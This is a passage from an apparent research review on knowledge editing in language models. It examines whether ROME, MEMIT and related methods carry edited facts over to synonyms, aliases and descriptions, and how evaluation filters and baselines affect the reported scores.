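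Three of Balogh's eight neurons (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the five that Niu and colleagues list for masculine pronouns in the same model. A neuron identified for Paris, Jupiter and "himself" is unlikely to store any of them. This counts against the knowledge neuron thesis, at least for GPT-2 Small. But it also weakens the case for a common mechanism behind facts and grammar, since the overlap may come from the search method. BERT may differ, since Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons in that model.

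Niu and colleagues also repeated the noise experiment that led Meng and colleagues to edit the middle layers. For facts, the original pattern held on average. Feed-forward parts mattered most in the middle layers, with a weaker effect in the late layers, and attention mattered most later on. For subject–verb agreement, the order reversed, with attention having its largest effect at around layer 25 and the feed-forward parts at layers 30 to 35. This result qualifies Meng and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it.

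### Occupations and capitals

ROME nearly always succeeds on the edit prompt, so Niu and colleagues tested its edits in other ways. The Anaxagoras example comes from their synonym test, for which they matched 50 fields of work from ParaRel with occupations, which gave 568 entries. The edit prompt is "Anaxagoras works in the field of" and the test prompt is "Anaxagoras is a". The edit from philosophy to linguistics passes if "linguist" is more probable than "philosopher".

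Their symmetry test checks whether an edit to a statement about a capital carries over to the reversed statement. In one version, the edit changes the model's completion of "Ottawa is the capital of" from "Canada" to "Italy". The edit passes if the model then prefers "Ottawa" to "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". In the other version, the edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, and it passes if the model then prefers "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of".

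| Test | Entries | GPT-2 XL, edit prompt | GPT-2 XL, test prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, edit prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work to occupation | 568 | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |
| City to country, reversed | 234 | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Country to city, reversed | 703 | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |

The first reversal is a fairer test than the second, but the edits did no better on it. If Ottawa is the capital of Italy, and Italy has only one capital, then the capital of Italy is Ottawa. But making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't stop it from also being the capital of Italy, so completing "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" is still consistent with the edit.

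Meng and colleagues had already said that each direction needs its own edit, so these failures are not surprising. It's less clear that they show the model lacks knowledge. A student who learns Latin vocabulary by translating into English may struggle to translate the same words back, but we would still say she knows something about what they mean. Recall in only one direction seems compatible with a limited kind of knowledge, though not with a store of propositions that can be retrieved in either direction.

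### What the unedited model would score

About half the edits passed the synonym test. This seems to conflict with the view that ROME, in Niu and colleagues' words, "can only edit the exact association between the tokens". If that were strictly true, we would not expect changing "linguistics" to affect "linguist".

But some of those passes may have nothing to do with the edit. The test compares only two probabilities, and the new occupation can already have the higher one before the edit. On CounterFact, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the new object the higher probability on 24.7% of Meng and colleagues' paraphrase prompts. Niu and colleagues report no such figure for their own prompts, and it could well be higher. They removed ill-formed entries, such as one that gave "Balkans" as a historian's field, but they describe no check that the unedited model could identify each person's field. If the model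 has learned nothing about someone, which of the two occupations gets the higher probability is more or less arbitrary, and the model will pass about half the time.

Let $b$ be the unedited model's pass rate and $s$ the pass rate after editing, and suppose that no edit turns a pass into a failure. Then edits changed the preference in a share

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

of the cases where there was something to change.

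| Pass rate before editing | Share changed, GPT-2 XL | Share changed, LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 58% |
| 25% | 36% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% |

So the same result could mean that half the edits carried over, or that hardly any did. With 568 entries, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so GPT-2 XL's result is consistent with random guessing. The missing baseline makes the experiment less informative, but I expect that correcting for it would help Niu and colleagues' case, since it can only lower the estimate of how many edits carried over. Running the 568 prompts on the unedited models would settle the matter and take little compute.

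The symmetry results need the same correction. GPT-2 XL's 24% and 25% are about what the unedited model scores on CounterFact, and may reflect no transfer at all. (If the model knows capitals better than it knows the average CounterFact item, its unedited score would be lower and some of those passes would be real.)

Even when an edit does transfer to an occupation, the transfer needn't involve meaning. "Linguistics" and "linguist" begin with the same letters and, depending on how the model splits words, may begin with the same token. An edit that makes this token more likely would then make both words more likely. Other pairs on the list, such as "aviation" and "pilot", have no such overlap, but Niu and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately. Shared spelling can't explain every case, because after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote "physician".

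### Whether the synonym test is fair

The synonym test keeps the subject's name, so the test prompt receives essentially the whole edit. When the model still answers "philosopher", the cause must be the new value or what the later layers do with it. The toothache edit probably failed instead because "tooth pain" receives only part of the edit. Niu and colleagues' evidence on synonyms of the subject is therefore one printed example with two rewordings, since their percentages don't measure such synonyms.

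Working in a field is also not quite the same as being its practitioner. Someone who works in aviation may be an engineer, and a philosopher can work in linguistics and still be a philosopher. A reader who learned only that Anaxagoras worked in linguistics might reasonably conclude that he was a philosopher who wrote about language. One could reply that the test is easy to pass, since "linguist" only has to rank above "philosopher", not be the model's top answer, and that the edit was meant to replace philosophy as his field, not add a second one. I think this reply works for most occupations but not for philosophers, who can work on nearly anything.

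The choice of prompt causes a more serious problem. While searching for the new value, ROME penalises changes to what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a". Niu and colleagues used that same prompt in their Anaxagoras test. To pass, ROME had to change "philosopher" to "linguist", the very change it was penalising, so some failures may show only that the penalty worked.

A good reply is that ROME could not change a person's field and hold their occupation fixed if the model treated the two as a single piece of information. The search would have to either make the change to "linguistics" less complete or let the occupation change from "philosopher". Efficacy was close to 100%, so the change to "linguistics" was evidently almost complete. Where the occupation stayed the same, ROME had found a value that produces "linguistics" after one phrase and "philosopher" after another,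 so the model can represent the two separately. This supports Niu and colleagues' claim that edits are tied to wording, but only if field and occupation are the same fact, which brings back the previous objection.

One could tell these explanations apart by repeating the edits without the penalty, or by keeping it and testing with a different prompt, such as "By profession, Anaxagoras was a". If the pass rate rose sharply, that would mean the penalty had caused the failures.

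### The authors and the pilots

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit grammar. GPT-2 XL continues "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "are", and they edited it to write "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it kept "are" when the sentence was about pilots. They take this as further evidence that ROME edits brittle patterns tied to particular words.

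But perhaps an edit about authors should not affect pilots. Locality scores penalise edits that spread to other subjects, so by that standard, not affecting pilots counts as a success.

Niu and colleagues could answer that grammar differs from facts such as where the Louvre is, because each building has its own location but English has one rule for all plural subjects. If the model applied a single stored rule and the edit had changed it, the model's output for the sentence about pilots would have changed along with its output for the sentence about authors. The example does show that ROME's edit did not change any such rule.

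Niu and colleagues used ROME on the subject "the authors", in effect creating an exception to subject-verb agreement for one noun phrase. The exception held when "dancers" replaced "taxi drivers" elsewhere in the sentence. This doesn't show that the model lacks the agreement rule, or that ROME can't edit facts. The edit also contains no proposition that could be right or wrong, since "the authors is" isn't a claim about authors. A better test would replace "authors" with "writers", the grammatical counterpart of replacing "toothache" with "tooth pain".

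### Where associations would spread

In the strict version of the view, an edit affects only the exact tokens involved. This is probably false, given the Curie example. A looser version allows edits to spread to words that the model uses in similar ways, but it could then explain any result, because a failed transfer would be taken to show that the edit is tied to tokens and a successful one that the tokens are associated.

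The looser version can still predict that edits will spread according to how similarly words are used, whether or not their meanings justify it. In informal experiments with ROME on GPT-2, run soon after the method appeared, one edit changed what cheese comes from, replacing milk with something else. The model's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, stayed the same, but such edits sometimes changed the answer for "cheddar" and other cheeses. Editing any one of the cheese words lowered the probability of "milk" for all the others tested, though often by too little to change the answer.

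The edits spread in both directions between general and specific terms, as one would expect if an edit reached any word whose key overlapped with that of the edited word. If edits followed meaning, they would spread in only one direction, because a claim about cheese in general should apply to feta, but a claim about feta should not apply to gouda. The result for "fromage" is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English text and may never have connected the word with "cheese". There were also few experiments, and the results varied with the prompt.

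In the same experiments, one edit changed Jeff Bezos's native language to French. The model then reliably gave the new answer when the prompt contained his name, but not when the prompt used "the founder of Amazon" instead. Another edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her through one of her films. These cases fit the association view, though a failure on a description is weaker evidence for it than a failure on a synonym.

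### From edits to storage

Even if ROME's edits are tied to words, Niu and colleagues' conclusion about the feed-forward layers doesn't follow from that alone, because ROME could write word associations into a layer that stores learned facts in some other form. Edited and learned facts do seem to differ. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited models gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for answers learned in training, and that learned answers were more stable under further training. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that ROME and MEMIT may suppress the original facts without rewriting them.

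Many researchers still accept that language models store facts in feed-forward layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence for this. That view is partly compatible with Niu and colleagues' findings, since a layer can store a fact in a form that doesn't carry over to every synonym. Their milder conclusion, that the knowledge neuron thesis is an oversimplification, seems right to me, but the edits can't establish that these layers contain no knowledge.

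Still, defenders of the thesis can't dismiss the failures as peculiar to ROME while citing ROME's successes. If edited facts are unlike learned ones, a successful edit is also poor evidence of where and how the model stores what it learned.

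## The view that edits reach the thing named, and the evidence from aliases

On another view, an edit that gives Prince a new sibling should also hold when a prompt calls him Prince Roger Nelson, which would not happen if the edit changed only associations between particular words. A model has to process a name before it can recall facts about the person, and its early layers may turn "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" into much the same vector. An edit to a later layer would then act on that vector and hold under either name. In ROME's formula, the alias would receive nearly all of the edit.

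On this view, an edit can fail under an alias that the model has never connected to the subject's other name, as may be true of "Jack Back" and "David Guetta". But edits should hold under familiar aliases about as often as they hold when the relation is reworded. They should also not change the model's answers about similar subjects, because an edit that made the model give the new answer to every question would pass any alias test.

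### What the model computes at the end of a name

The view gets some support from where models recall facts. Meng and colleagues traced recall in GPT-2 XL to the last token of the subject's name, and *SUIT* cites Geva and colleagues (2023), among others, for the finding that models gather a subject's attributes mainly at that token. We would expect this if the model builds a representation of the subject as it processes the name. But it could also happen because the last token is the first place where the whole name is available in a GPT-style model.

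*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* helps to rule this out. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens, and every token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it, so all the tokens of a name have access to the whole name. The paper repeated Meng and colleagues' noise experiment on two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers again mattered most at the subject's last token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out than in ordinary models. MEMIT's edits worked best there too. In a related model, LLaDA-1.5, efficacy was 95% for edits at the last token of the subject, 68% at the first token and 41% at the token just after the name. (Dream started from the weights of an ordinary model and might have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA did not.)

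None of this shows that two names for one person lead to similar vectors, since the model could gather one set of attributes at the end of "Prince" and a separate set at the end of "Prince Roger Nelson". Yan and colleagues' measurements in LLaMA-2 are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. A renamed subject usually received less than half of the edit, yet most of the edits held. If the layers below the edit turned every name into a single representation, renamed subjects should have received nearly all of the edit.

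### Seven methods tested on aliases

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested seven editing methods on questions that call the subject by another name. They took the names from the "also known as" field of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4 write synonyms for subjects that Wikidata lacked. This gave 293 questions based on zsRE and 213 based on CounterFact. An edit passes if the new answer is the model's most probable answer.

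The methods work in different ways. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer. T-Patcher adds a few neurons to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it corrects. MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. SERAC leaves the model unchanged and stores the edits separately, with a classifier that sends matching questions to a small second model. IKE, a form of in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt along with 32 worked examples. The table gives the results for GPT-J. Locality here is the share of answers about CounterFact's neighbouring subjects that stay the same.

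| Method | Efficacy (zsRE) | Alias score | Locality (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 55% | 73% | 1% |
| SERAC | 90% | 18% | 99% |
| T-Patcher | 97% | 97% | 8% |
| MEND | 98% | 42% | 94% |
| ROME | 99% | 37% | 94% |
| MEMIT | 99% | 28% | 97% |
| IKE | 100% | 89% | 36% |

In GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger open model, the alias scores were 45% for ROME, 31% for MEMIT and 86% for IKE. Yao and colleagues conclude that SERAC, MEND, ROME and MEMIT adapt to one expression for the subject but fail to generalise to the concept, while FT-L, T-Patcher and IKE work well with the alias.

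The last column shows that the three methods that do well on aliases are also the three that most often change the answers about neighbouring subjects. This makes their success on aliases less impressive, because an edit that spreads to anything resembling the original prompt will reach aliases along with much else. An edit about one particular thing should score well in both columns, and none of the seven methods does.

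IKE's result is also weak evidence because the model reads the new answer in its prompt and can pass by repeating it, without connecting the two names. SERAC's low score is no better as evidence of how GPT-J represents subjects, because it comes from SERAC's classifier and small second model.

The low scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND are the real evidence against the view that edits reach the thing named, but there are two problems with them. The first is that many of the questions seem to change more than the name. One printed example changes "Table tennis was formulated in?" to "ping pang, that originated in?", and another changes a question about when the Liu Song dynasty was abolished to one about "the end of the Former Song dynasty". Rewording the relation usually lowers scores only slightly (ROME's paraphrase score on zsRE was 95%), but wording this awkward could lower them more.

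The other problem is that Yao and colleagues describe no check that GPT-J recognised the new names. In a separate reasoning test, they kept a question only if the model could already supply the linking fact. Without a similar check on the names, we can't tell how many of the failures involve names like "PR domain containing 16", which GPT-J may never have connected with the gene PRDM16.

### The alias test in RippleEdits

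Cohen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result, although they also took their aliases from Wikidata and tested two of the same models. For each edit, their program puts every alias of the subject into a handwritten sentence for the relation, such as "The date of birth of … is". Only the name changes, which avoids the first problem with Yao and colleagues' questions. In a manual check of 200 questions of all types, 98.5% were grammatical, and the exceptions contained a name in another language.

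The benchmark has three sets of edits: 2,000 facts that were new to Wikidata, with an average of 1.8 alias questions per edit; 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, with an average of 1.3; and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects, with an average of 4.7. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens per question and count a pass if those tokens contain the new object's name or any of its aliases.

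They also apply two filters. They drop an edit if the model fails to give the new answer to the direct question, and they drop a test question if the model couldn't answer it correctly before the edit. For an alias question, this presumably means that the model had to give the old answer under the alias. (A newly injected fact may have no old answer, and it is less clear what the rule requires there.)

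The alias scores were at least 86.8% for every combination of method, model and set. The methods included ROME, MEMIT, MEND and a simple form of in-context editing, where the prompt begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact. With GPT-3, in-context editing scored 100% on all three sets. Aliases were by far the easiest kind of change to handle. On questions about the logical consequences of an edit, for example, ROME averaged 26.5% with GPT-2 XL.

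For ROME in GPT-J, one test gives an alias score of 37% and the other at least 87%. Chance can't explain a gap that large. If alias questions passed the filters about as often as other questions, Cohen and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 XL are based on roughly 300 alias questions in the random set, 450 in the recent set and 2,400 in the popular set.

The passes in RippleEdits are also better evidence than those in Niu and colleagues' occupation test, many of which might have occurred without any edit. In RippleEdits, the new object is often a name that an unedited model would almost never produce. One edit gives Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, and another makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the spouse of Bill Gates. If the model names Carminowe when asked for a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, the edit must be responsible, and the strict version of the association view can't explain that.

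### Later runs of the same test

Three later papers reran the alias test on edits from the popular set, and their scores range from almost zero to perfect.

| Run | Edits scored | ROME | MEMIT | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | about 720 | at least 0.87 | at least 0.87 | – |
| *SUIT* | up to 100 | – | 0.13 | – |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Llama 3 | 44 | – | 1.00 | – |
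| The same paper, Qwen2.5 | 99 | – | 1.00 | – |
| *The Anatomy of an Edit*, GPT-2 XL | 120 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| The same paper, LLaMA-2 7B | 120 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In *SUIT*, AlphaEdit and the paper's own method both scored 1.000 on aliases, while MEMIT scored only 0.131. MEMIT's low score seems to reflect general damage to the model from its edits, or some other problem with that run, so it is not good evidence that MEMIT's edits are tied to one name and AlphaEdit's are not. MEMIT also scored just 0.074 on a test of whether the model still gives the subject's other, true answers (that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister, for example), while the other two methods scored 1.000. A failure to connect two names would not make the model lose those answers.

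The same group's later work on diffusion models supports this reading, because there MEMIT scored 1.00 on aliases in Llama 3. That score covers only the edits that worked on the direct question, which were 44 out of 100. But dropping the failed edits can't explain the whole difference. If 44% of edits work and all of those carry over to aliases, the unfiltered score should be at least 0.44, well above 0.131.

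The perfect scores are also puzzling. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an alias score of 1.00 in all six of its conditions, which cover two ordinary models and two diffusion models each edited in two ways. Between 18 and 99 edits worked in each condition. At the popular set's average of 4.7 aliases per edit, that would give 85 to 465 alias questions, but the paper doesn't report how many passed the second filter. *SUIT* doesn't report a count either.

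A perfect score is much stronger evidence when it covers more questions. If the model passed all 465 independent questions, its true pass rate would almost certainly be above 99%, which is higher than most methods achieve when a prompt rewords the relation but keeps the name. If only ten questions were left, a perfect score would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as 74%.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* is the most informative of the three because it scores every method on the same 120 edits and does not mention excluding failed edits. ROME's alias scores of 0.53 and 0.73 lie between the two original results and are reasonably consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that about 61% of ROME's edits held for renamed subjects.

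The near-zero scores for in-context editing are harder to explain. The method, IKE, worked on more than 90% of the direct questions in both models and scored 89% on aliases in Yao and colleagues' test. Some of IKE's worked examples show the model keeping its old answer about a different fact, which might have led it to treat an unfamiliar name as a different subject. But Yao and colleagues used the same kind of examples, so it seems at least as likely that the two teams assembled their prompts differently.

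### How filtering can turn a low score into a perfect one

Suppose an experimenter makes 100 edits and asks one alias question about each. Half of the edits fail on the direct question, and all of these fail on the alias question too. For 12 of the 50 edits that work, the model gave the old answer to the alias question before the edit, and it gives the new answer afterward in all 12 cases. It also gives the new answer in 3 of the other 38 cases. The numbers in this table are invented.

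| Questions counted (invented example) | Number | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Only those where the edit worked | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Only those where the edit worked and the model knew the answer under the alias | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes should care about the 15% score. The 100% score is a better measure of what edits change, because a failed edit can't carry over to anything and an alias that the model doesn't know can't test the edit. The view that edits reach the thing named applies only to the cases in the last row.

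Still, the filters tend to select easy cases. A model is more likely to give the old answer under an alias if the subject is famous or the alias looks like the usual name. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J had already answered about a third of the questions in the recent and random sets correctly, and 76% of those in the popular set. The filter for successful edits also tends to keep those that push the model most strongly towards the new answer, and these are the most likely to hold under an alias.

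Filters also make it hard to compare methods, because each method is scored on a different set of edits. In the diffusion paper, a correction to MEMIT raised the share of edits that worked in LLaDA from 18% to 58%, but the score for logical consequences fell from 0.33 to 0.14. The score fell because the correction let more difficult edits into the sample, not because it made the edits shallower. On the nine facts where both versions worked and there was a question to ask, both scored 0.33.

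The filters could explain most of the disagreement about ROME, but something else probably contributed. We can estimate a rough upper limit on their effect for GPT-2 XL. *The Anatomy of an Edit* gives ROME an efficacy of 96% and an alias score of 53%. If every alias pass came from an edit that worked, dropping the failed edits would raise the score only to 55%. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL already knew the answers to 71% of the popular questions. If the same share applies to aliases and all the passes fall within it, the second filter would raise the score to 78%, still short of 87%.

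The filter on failed edits is irrelevant to Yao and colleagues' result, since ROME's efficacy was 99%. Whether GPT-J knew the aliases could matter a lot. If ROME's edits held for 87% of the aliases that GPT-J knew and for none of the others, GPT-J would need to have known 43% of them for ROME to score 37%. That is quite plausible given how many RippleEdits questions GPT-J got right. But the same calculation for MEMIT, which was tested on the same questions, gives 32% instead of 43%, so GPT-J's knowledge of the aliases can't fully explain both methods' scores.

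These filters still don't guarantee a pass. The toothache edit would survive both of them, yet it failed on both synonyms.

### Probability, exact match and free generation

The scoring rule may well explain the rest of the gap. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, argue that most papers overstate the success of edits because they check only whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, not whether the model produces it. *SUIT* scores the same edits both ways, and the results can differ widely. For one method, NSE, efficacy in Llama 3 was 83.7% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and 1.4% when the model had to produce it. The paraphrase scores were 53.1% and 5.8%.

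In that experiment, MEND's edits broke the model, which scored zero on a set of general language tasks and never produced the new answer. Comparing the two probabilities still gave MEND a paraphrase score of 53.1%, because a broken model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one about half the time. An alias score based on such a comparison would be nearly worthless without a baseline.

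Neither Yao and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues used that rule for aliases, and their two rules differ in strictness. Yao and colleagues required the new answer to be the most probable one, which can count an edit as a failure even when it has carried over to the alias. *SUIT* found that unedited Llama 3 very often starts its answers to zsRE questions with a word such as "the" or "he", or writes a full sentence, so the expected answer doesn't come first. An edit trains the model to give the new answer immediately after the edit prompt. Under an alias, where the edit has a weaker effect, the model may return to its usual style, begin with "the" and give the right answer a few words later.

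Cohen and colleagues' rule would count that answer as correct, since it allows 20 tokens. But the rule is too lenient, because a heavily edited model may mention the new object somewhere in those 20 tokens without giving it as the answer. So Yao and colleagues' scores are probably too low and Cohen and colleagues' too high.

On zsRE, *SUIT* gives partial credit for the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the preceding ones. By that measure, GPT-J scores 27% before any edit, about the same as MEMIT's alias score of 28% in Yao and colleagues' test. Yao and colleagues count only whole answers, so the baseline by their measure should be much lower, but they report no score for the unedited model.

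### Aliases that contain the original name

Even a fair alias score would not show whether the edit applies to a person or only to a string of tokens, because many aliases share tokens with the usual name. Suppose, as in RippleEdits' own example, that the edit prompt begins "The siblings of Prince" and the test prompt begins "The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson". Both prompts are identical up to "Prince", so the edited layer produces the full new value at that token in both, and attention in later layers can carry it forward to the answer. The model could therefore pass the test without representing Prince and Prince Roger Nelson as the same man.

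An alias that ends like the original name has a similar but smaller advantage. "Jeffrey Preston Bezos" and "Jeff Bezos" end in the same word, and the last token has a large influence on the key. Aliases of famous people are often longer or shorter versions of the usual name, which may partly explain why scores on RippleEdits are high. The examples Yao and colleagues print ("ping pang" for table tennis, "PR domain containing 16" for PRDM16) have less in common with the original names.

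*SUIT* provides indirect evidence about how edits reach aliases. The method splits each key into a part that is much the same for all subjects and a part that varies between them, and it edits using only the second part. After edits by MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the common part accounted for 28% and 46% of the edit's effect on the edited layer's output for the edit prompt, measured as a squared length. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, it accounted for 68% and 81%. With SUIT, it accounted for only 0.4% for the edit prompt and 2% for neighbouring subjects. SUIT still scored 1.000 on aliases, so its edits apparently don't need the common part to reach another name and must rely on something particular to the subject. That could be a representation of the person, but it could equally be the tokens that the two names share.

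Existing data could easily separate these possibilities. RippleEdits contains thousands of alias questions, which an experimenter could sort by whether the alias contains the original name, ends in the same token or shares no tokens with it. A high score in the last group, among aliases that the model knew beforehand, would be strong evidence that edits reach the thing named. If the score were high only for aliases with shared tokens, the association view would explain the results better. None of these papers reports scores for these groups separately.

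Wrong answers could also be evidence, because an edit that misses an alias should leave the old answer in place. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 wrong answers by GPT-2 XL after ROME's edits and found the old answer in only 27%. In 31% the model wrote that the answer was unknown or something similar, and in 42% it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. But the sample mixes all six kinds of test, and most of the failures must come from the harder tests, so it is weak evidence about aliases in particular.

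### Aliases and descriptions

When a prompt describes the subject instead of naming it, the edits almost always fail. In *SUIT* and the diffusion paper, every method, including those with perfect scores on aliases, scored zero on questions such as "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, ROME and MEMIT scored between 0.00 and 0.04. Cohen and colleagues originally reported higher scores in GPT-2 XL, averaging 38% for ROME and 39% for MEMIT over the three sets. The later runs used only the popular set, which may account for some of the difference.

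One might take this as evidence for the association view, because a person who knew that Prince founded the label could work out who the founder's new sibling is.

But another explanation is that the description leads the model to Prince too late for the edit to have any effect. To get from the description to Prince, the model has to recall who founded the label, and it seems to recall such facts in the middle layers, which are also the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Each token passes through each layer only once, so by the time the vector at the end of "Paisley Park Records" contains anything about Prince, it may already be past the edited layer. An alias doesn't have this problem if the model can recognise it as a name for Prince in its early layers.

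Two findings fit this explanation. In-context editing makes the new fact available to every layer, and with GPT-3 it scored 91%, 90% and 66% on descriptions in the three sets. *The Anatomy of an Edit* also tested two methods, SAKE and MEGA, that leave the weights alone and adjust the model's internal vectors as it runs. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, SAKE acted on the last layer and MEGA on layers 31 to 47. SAKE scored 0.35 on descriptions and MEGA scored 0.45, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero.

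Neither finding is conclusive. GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2 XL and had the new answer in its prompt. MEGA was fitted to 100 paraphrases of each edit and ten prompts about its logical implications. Some of these may have resembled the test questions, so MEGA's success may not be due to the layers it acts on. A cleaner experiment would make the same ROME edit at several depths and test whether edits at later layers do better on descriptions, provided they still work on the name.

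## The view that the failures lie in the editing method, not in how facts are stored

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the stored fact, by adding an override that takes effect only when the prompt contains a particular expression, such as "toothache". The model could then have a single record of the fact about dentists, and "tooth pain" would still lead to the old answer. So when an edit to "toothache" fails on "tooth pain", it follows that the model stores the fact separately for each expression only if the edit rewrote the stored fact. In that case, a single record would have produced the new answer for both expressions.

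Similarly, if two links lead to the same web page, redirecting one sends its readers elsewhere, but the page doesn't change and the other link still leads to it.

ROME's design makes this view plausible, because its update responds to little besides the edited subject's key. A failure on a synonym may therefore reflect that design, in which case it would not support Niu and colleagues' conclusion that feed-forward layers hold only patterns of tokens.

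If the failures lie in the editing method, some other way of teaching the same model the same fact should carry over to synonyms that the training text left out. Without this prediction, the view would be impossible to test, because one could blame the method for any failure.

### Three pictures of storage

Suppose a model answers "dentist" whether it is asked who treats a toothache or who treats tooth pain. It might store this fact once and reach it from either name, or store a separate copy for each name. The copies might also overlap, so that some weights contribute to the answer for both names and others for only one. An experimenter edits the answer for one name and then asks the model about the other.

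| How the model stores the fact | If the edit rewrites what the edited name draws on | If the edit adds an override for the edited name |
|---|---|---|
| One record | Holds under both names | Holds under the edited name only |
| Separate copies | Holds under the edited name only | Holds under the edited name only |
| Overlapping copies | Holds partly, or for some pairs of names | Holds under the edited name only |

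An edit can fail to carry over to another name for the same subject however the model stores the fact, even if it stores the fact only once. A successful carry-over is more informative because it is evidence against fully separate copies for each name, provided that the edit doesn't also spread to unrelated subjects.

Running the experiment in reverse, from B to A, adds less than one might hope. The direction should make no difference if the model stores one record or separate copies, but it could if the copies overlap. Suppose the copy behind "tooth pain" included everything in the copy behind "toothache" and more. Rewriting the "tooth pain" copy would change the answer under both names, while rewriting the "toothache" copy would leave part of the "tooth pain" copy unchanged. A one-way result might therefore look like evidence of overlap.

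However, ROME can produce a one-way result however the model stores the fact. The share of an edit that reaches B from A and the share that reaches A from B have the same numerator but different denominators:

$$a_{A \to B} = \frac{k_A^\top C^{-1} k_B}{k_A^\top C^{-1} k_A}, \qquad a_{B \to A} = \frac{k_A^\top C^{-1} k_B}{k_B^\top C^{-1} k_B}.$$

With the keys from the invented case, $(2, 1)$ for A and $(2, -0.5)$ for B, the share is 0.25 from A to B and 0.4 from B to A. If a share of 0.3 were enough to flip the answer, only an edit to B would carry over.

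Removing information would be a more useful test than adding it. If damaging the weights that produce the answer to A also destroys the answer to B but leaves other facts intact, the two answers must depend on some of the same weights.

### Edits that work away from the stored fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works better at the layer where the model seems to store the fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and ran Meng and colleagues' noise experiment, also called causal tracing, on each of them. For each layer, they restored the feed-forward outputs in a window of five layers and computed how much of the lost probability of the right answer $o$ came back:

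$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{P(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}.$$

They then edited the same facts with ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible increase.

If edits work by rewriting the stored fact, they should work best where tracing locates it. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still generally worked.

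These percentages are less striking than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Tracing therefore had little variation to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left plenty of room for tracing to improve the prediction, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

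They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. This removes the usual reason for accepting the hidden premise that ROME edits the place where the fact is stored, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. Tracing measures which vectors carry a fact while the model runs, and the weights that supplied the fact could be somewhere else.

The paraphrases in these experiments also keep the subject's exact name. A direct test of the view would compare how often edits at different layers carry over to synonyms. If edits at the layers where tracing peaks carried over to "tooth pain" more often than edits elsewhere, that would suggest some edits change a shared record while others do not.

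### Neurons found under different wordings

The work of Chen and colleagues on knowledge neurons is harder to explain away, because searching for neurons doesn't change the model. Let $N_i$ be the set of neurons that the search finds under wording $i$ of a fact. Their consistency score is the share of these neurons that turn up under more than one wording:

$$CS = \frac{\big|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}\big|}{\big|\bigcup_i N_i\big|}.$$

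If two wordings have four neurons each, sharing one neuron gives a score of 1/7 (0.14), and sharing two gives 2/6 (0.33). The share of facts below the cut-off was 77% in LLaMA3-8B but lower in older models, at 55% in LLaMA-2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the facts that passed in LLaMA3-8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. These results fit separate or overlapping copies of a fact better than a single record.

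The score also predicted how well edits carried over to other wordings. Chen and colleagues changed facts in LLaMA3-8B by altering the neurons found under one wording. Edits to consistent facts scored 0.30 on that wording and 0.29 on the others, while edits to inconsistent facts scored 0.29 and 0.08. The method was the same both times, so the difference must come from the facts or from how the model stores them. This is probably the best evidence against blaming the method alone.

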